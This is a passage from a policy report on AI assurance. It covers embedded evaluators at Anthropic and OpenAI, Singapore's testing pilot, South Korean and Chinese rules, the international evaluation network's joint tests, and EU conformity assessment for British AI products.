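### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have gone further by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff from METR would have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

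| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Embedded assessors can examine things that a pre-release test would miss. They might learn that a company uses a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or that managers ignored a warning from their own safety team. AISI cannot count on learning either of these from testing a copy of the model.

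Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot send the examiner away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill may also soften its criticism to keep its access, even if nobody asks it to.

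The right to publish is the best protection against this, so the limits on it matter. Some redactions are reasonable, such as details of how to get past a model's safeguards, but a company could also call an embarrassing fact confidential. Each report should state how many passages the company removed, what they were about, and whether the removals affect the conclusions. It should also give the length of any delay, since a warning published three months after a release does little for people who have been using the model.

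### Singapore's pairs of testers and users

Singapore has tried to build a market for assurance by having companies test real products together. Its first tool, AI Verify, covers 11 principles and combines a questionnaire about how a company manages an AI system with software that measures properties such as fairness and robustness. It sets no minimum ethical standard, and completing it does not guarantee that the system is safe. The software suits models that classify cases or predict quantities, so Singapore later added Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models.

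In February 2025 the government and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains these tools, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Changi General Hospital, for instance, worked with the technology company SoftServe on a tool that processed medical reports. The British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a Singaporean service that helps the public check suspicious messages.

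The pilot tested whole applications rather than the models beneath them, which is what a hospital or bank needs. The foundation's report on the pilot drew four main lessons:

- Test what matters in the setting. A list of general risks does not show which mistakes would harm this hospital's patients.
- Do not expect suitable test data to exist already. Testers often had to create realistic or deliberately difficult cases.
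- Look inside the application. If a tool first retrieves a patient's records and then summarises them, testing each step separately shows whether a bad summary came from the wrong record or from poor writing.
- Use language models as markers with caution. They can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but people have to check a sample of the marks.

These lessons are sensible, and they are more useful to a buyer than a list of principles because they come from practical work. But the participants volunteered, and the pilot was not designed to measure whether testing reduced harm. It also did not compare testers, since each pair worked on a different product.

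Britain could copy the pilot fairly cheaply. That would bring hospitals and banks into the new assurance consortium's work. Before writing guidelines on access, the consortium would also get evidence about what assessors need to see.

### South Korea and China

South Korea chose a general law with light penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, recruitment and loans. Companies must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. They need only try to obtain outside certification, although public bodies should favour certified products. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about £15,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A large company could treat such a fine as a minor cost, so preference in public purchasing may influence suppliers more.

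China has gone furthest in setting numerical pass marks. Providers of public chatbots must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published by a Chinese standards committee in 2024 and later made a national standard, sets out the tests. The provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

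This criterion has a metric, a sample size and a threshold, so two assessors could apply it in much the same way. The test for wrongful refusals is also a good idea, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise look very safe. But a precise criterion can still serve a bad aim. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values", so a chatbot can fail by giving an accurate answer about Chinese politics.

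### The international network

AISI and its foreign counterparts have tried to agree on how to test advanced models. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member, although Chinese developers make some of the best models that anyone can download.

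In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. The narrower purpose probably makes cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to report a test. But the network now has less to offer on what governments should do when a model fails a test.

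Members have run three joint tests, which were as much about the methods as about the models:

- November 2024: members tested the same model on two platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the exercise to examine how differences in method affected the results.
- February 2025: Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes. The final report covered ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English.
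- July 2025: members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports.

The language test has the clearest practical use. A British hospital whose patients speak Urdu or Polish should not assume that a chatbot's English safety results also hold in those languages.

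In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep useful logs. Two laboratories can easily differ on these points. If one gives a model ten attempts at a task and the other gives it one, their scores will differ even if both work carefully.

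Members also published their own advice. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems rather than models. Canada's argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but withhold material that would help attackers or let developers train on the test. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This advice would improve much ordinary assurance too, because money spent on a test that cannot change a decision is wasted.

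The network's members have common methods but do not yet recognise one another's results. A developer cannot automatically satisfy the EU with a result from AISI. The September dispute over AISI's access also showed that one member's government can delay another's testing. The network would be more valuable if its members agreed to share urgent findings and to accept one another's results for well-defined tests. That would avoid repeated work and leave more time to check results that look wrong.

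### A British product in the EU

If the British X-ray vendor sold its software to a hospital in Lyon, the EU AI Act would apply to the vendor. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. The software would also have to comply with EU medical device law, which generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software.

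If the vendor already has a favourable assessment from a British approved body, it cannot simply use this in place of an EU one. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* explains that foreign assessors can do a notified body's work only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. The post-Brexit trade agreement includes no such recognition for medical devices. The vendor therefore needs a notified body in the EU, though this could be the Dutch arm of a British company such as BSI.

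Much of the vendor's evidence can still be useful:

| British evidence | What it can do in the EU |
|---|---|
| Trial results on British patients | Support the application, if the patients and scanners are similar enough to those in the EU |
| A risk register or an assurance case | Supply material for the technical documents |
| A British firm's bias audit | Serve as evidence, which the notified body may question or repeat |
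| A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 | Suggest that the vendor keeps good records, but give no presumption of conformity |
| A British approved body's certificate | Show that somebody has examined the product, but not replace the EU assessment |

The EU may accept data from British assessors but not their conclusions, so a certificate without the underlying data will be of little use in Lyon. The vendor should therefore ask its British assessors for the full methods and results, and make sure that its contracts allow a notified body to see them.

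If the vendor lawfully puts the software on the EU market before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties will generally apply only after a significant design change or, if the software is meant for public authorities, from August 2030. Medical device law will apply throughout. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the duties begin. A vendor that plans to launch later in 2028 should book its assessment early, because many others will probably want one at the same time.

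A British recruitment firm would have an easier time because it can assess its own tool without a notified body, though it must appoint a representative in the EU. It could hire a British assessor to test the tool for bias and include the report in its technical documents. British assurance firms may therefore find more export business in recruitment and credit scoring than in medicine, because clients in those fields will have a legal reason to want good evidence and the assessor will not have to be a notified body under EU law.

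For products that do need an assessment, Britain could seek a mutual recognition agreement with the EU. That would spare vendors a second assessment, but the EU would want proof that British bodies are competent and independent. DSIT's plan for the assurance market does little to provide that proof. A register of individual professionals would not meet the EU's requirements, which apply to organisations, so Britain would also need to accredit the firms that employ them.
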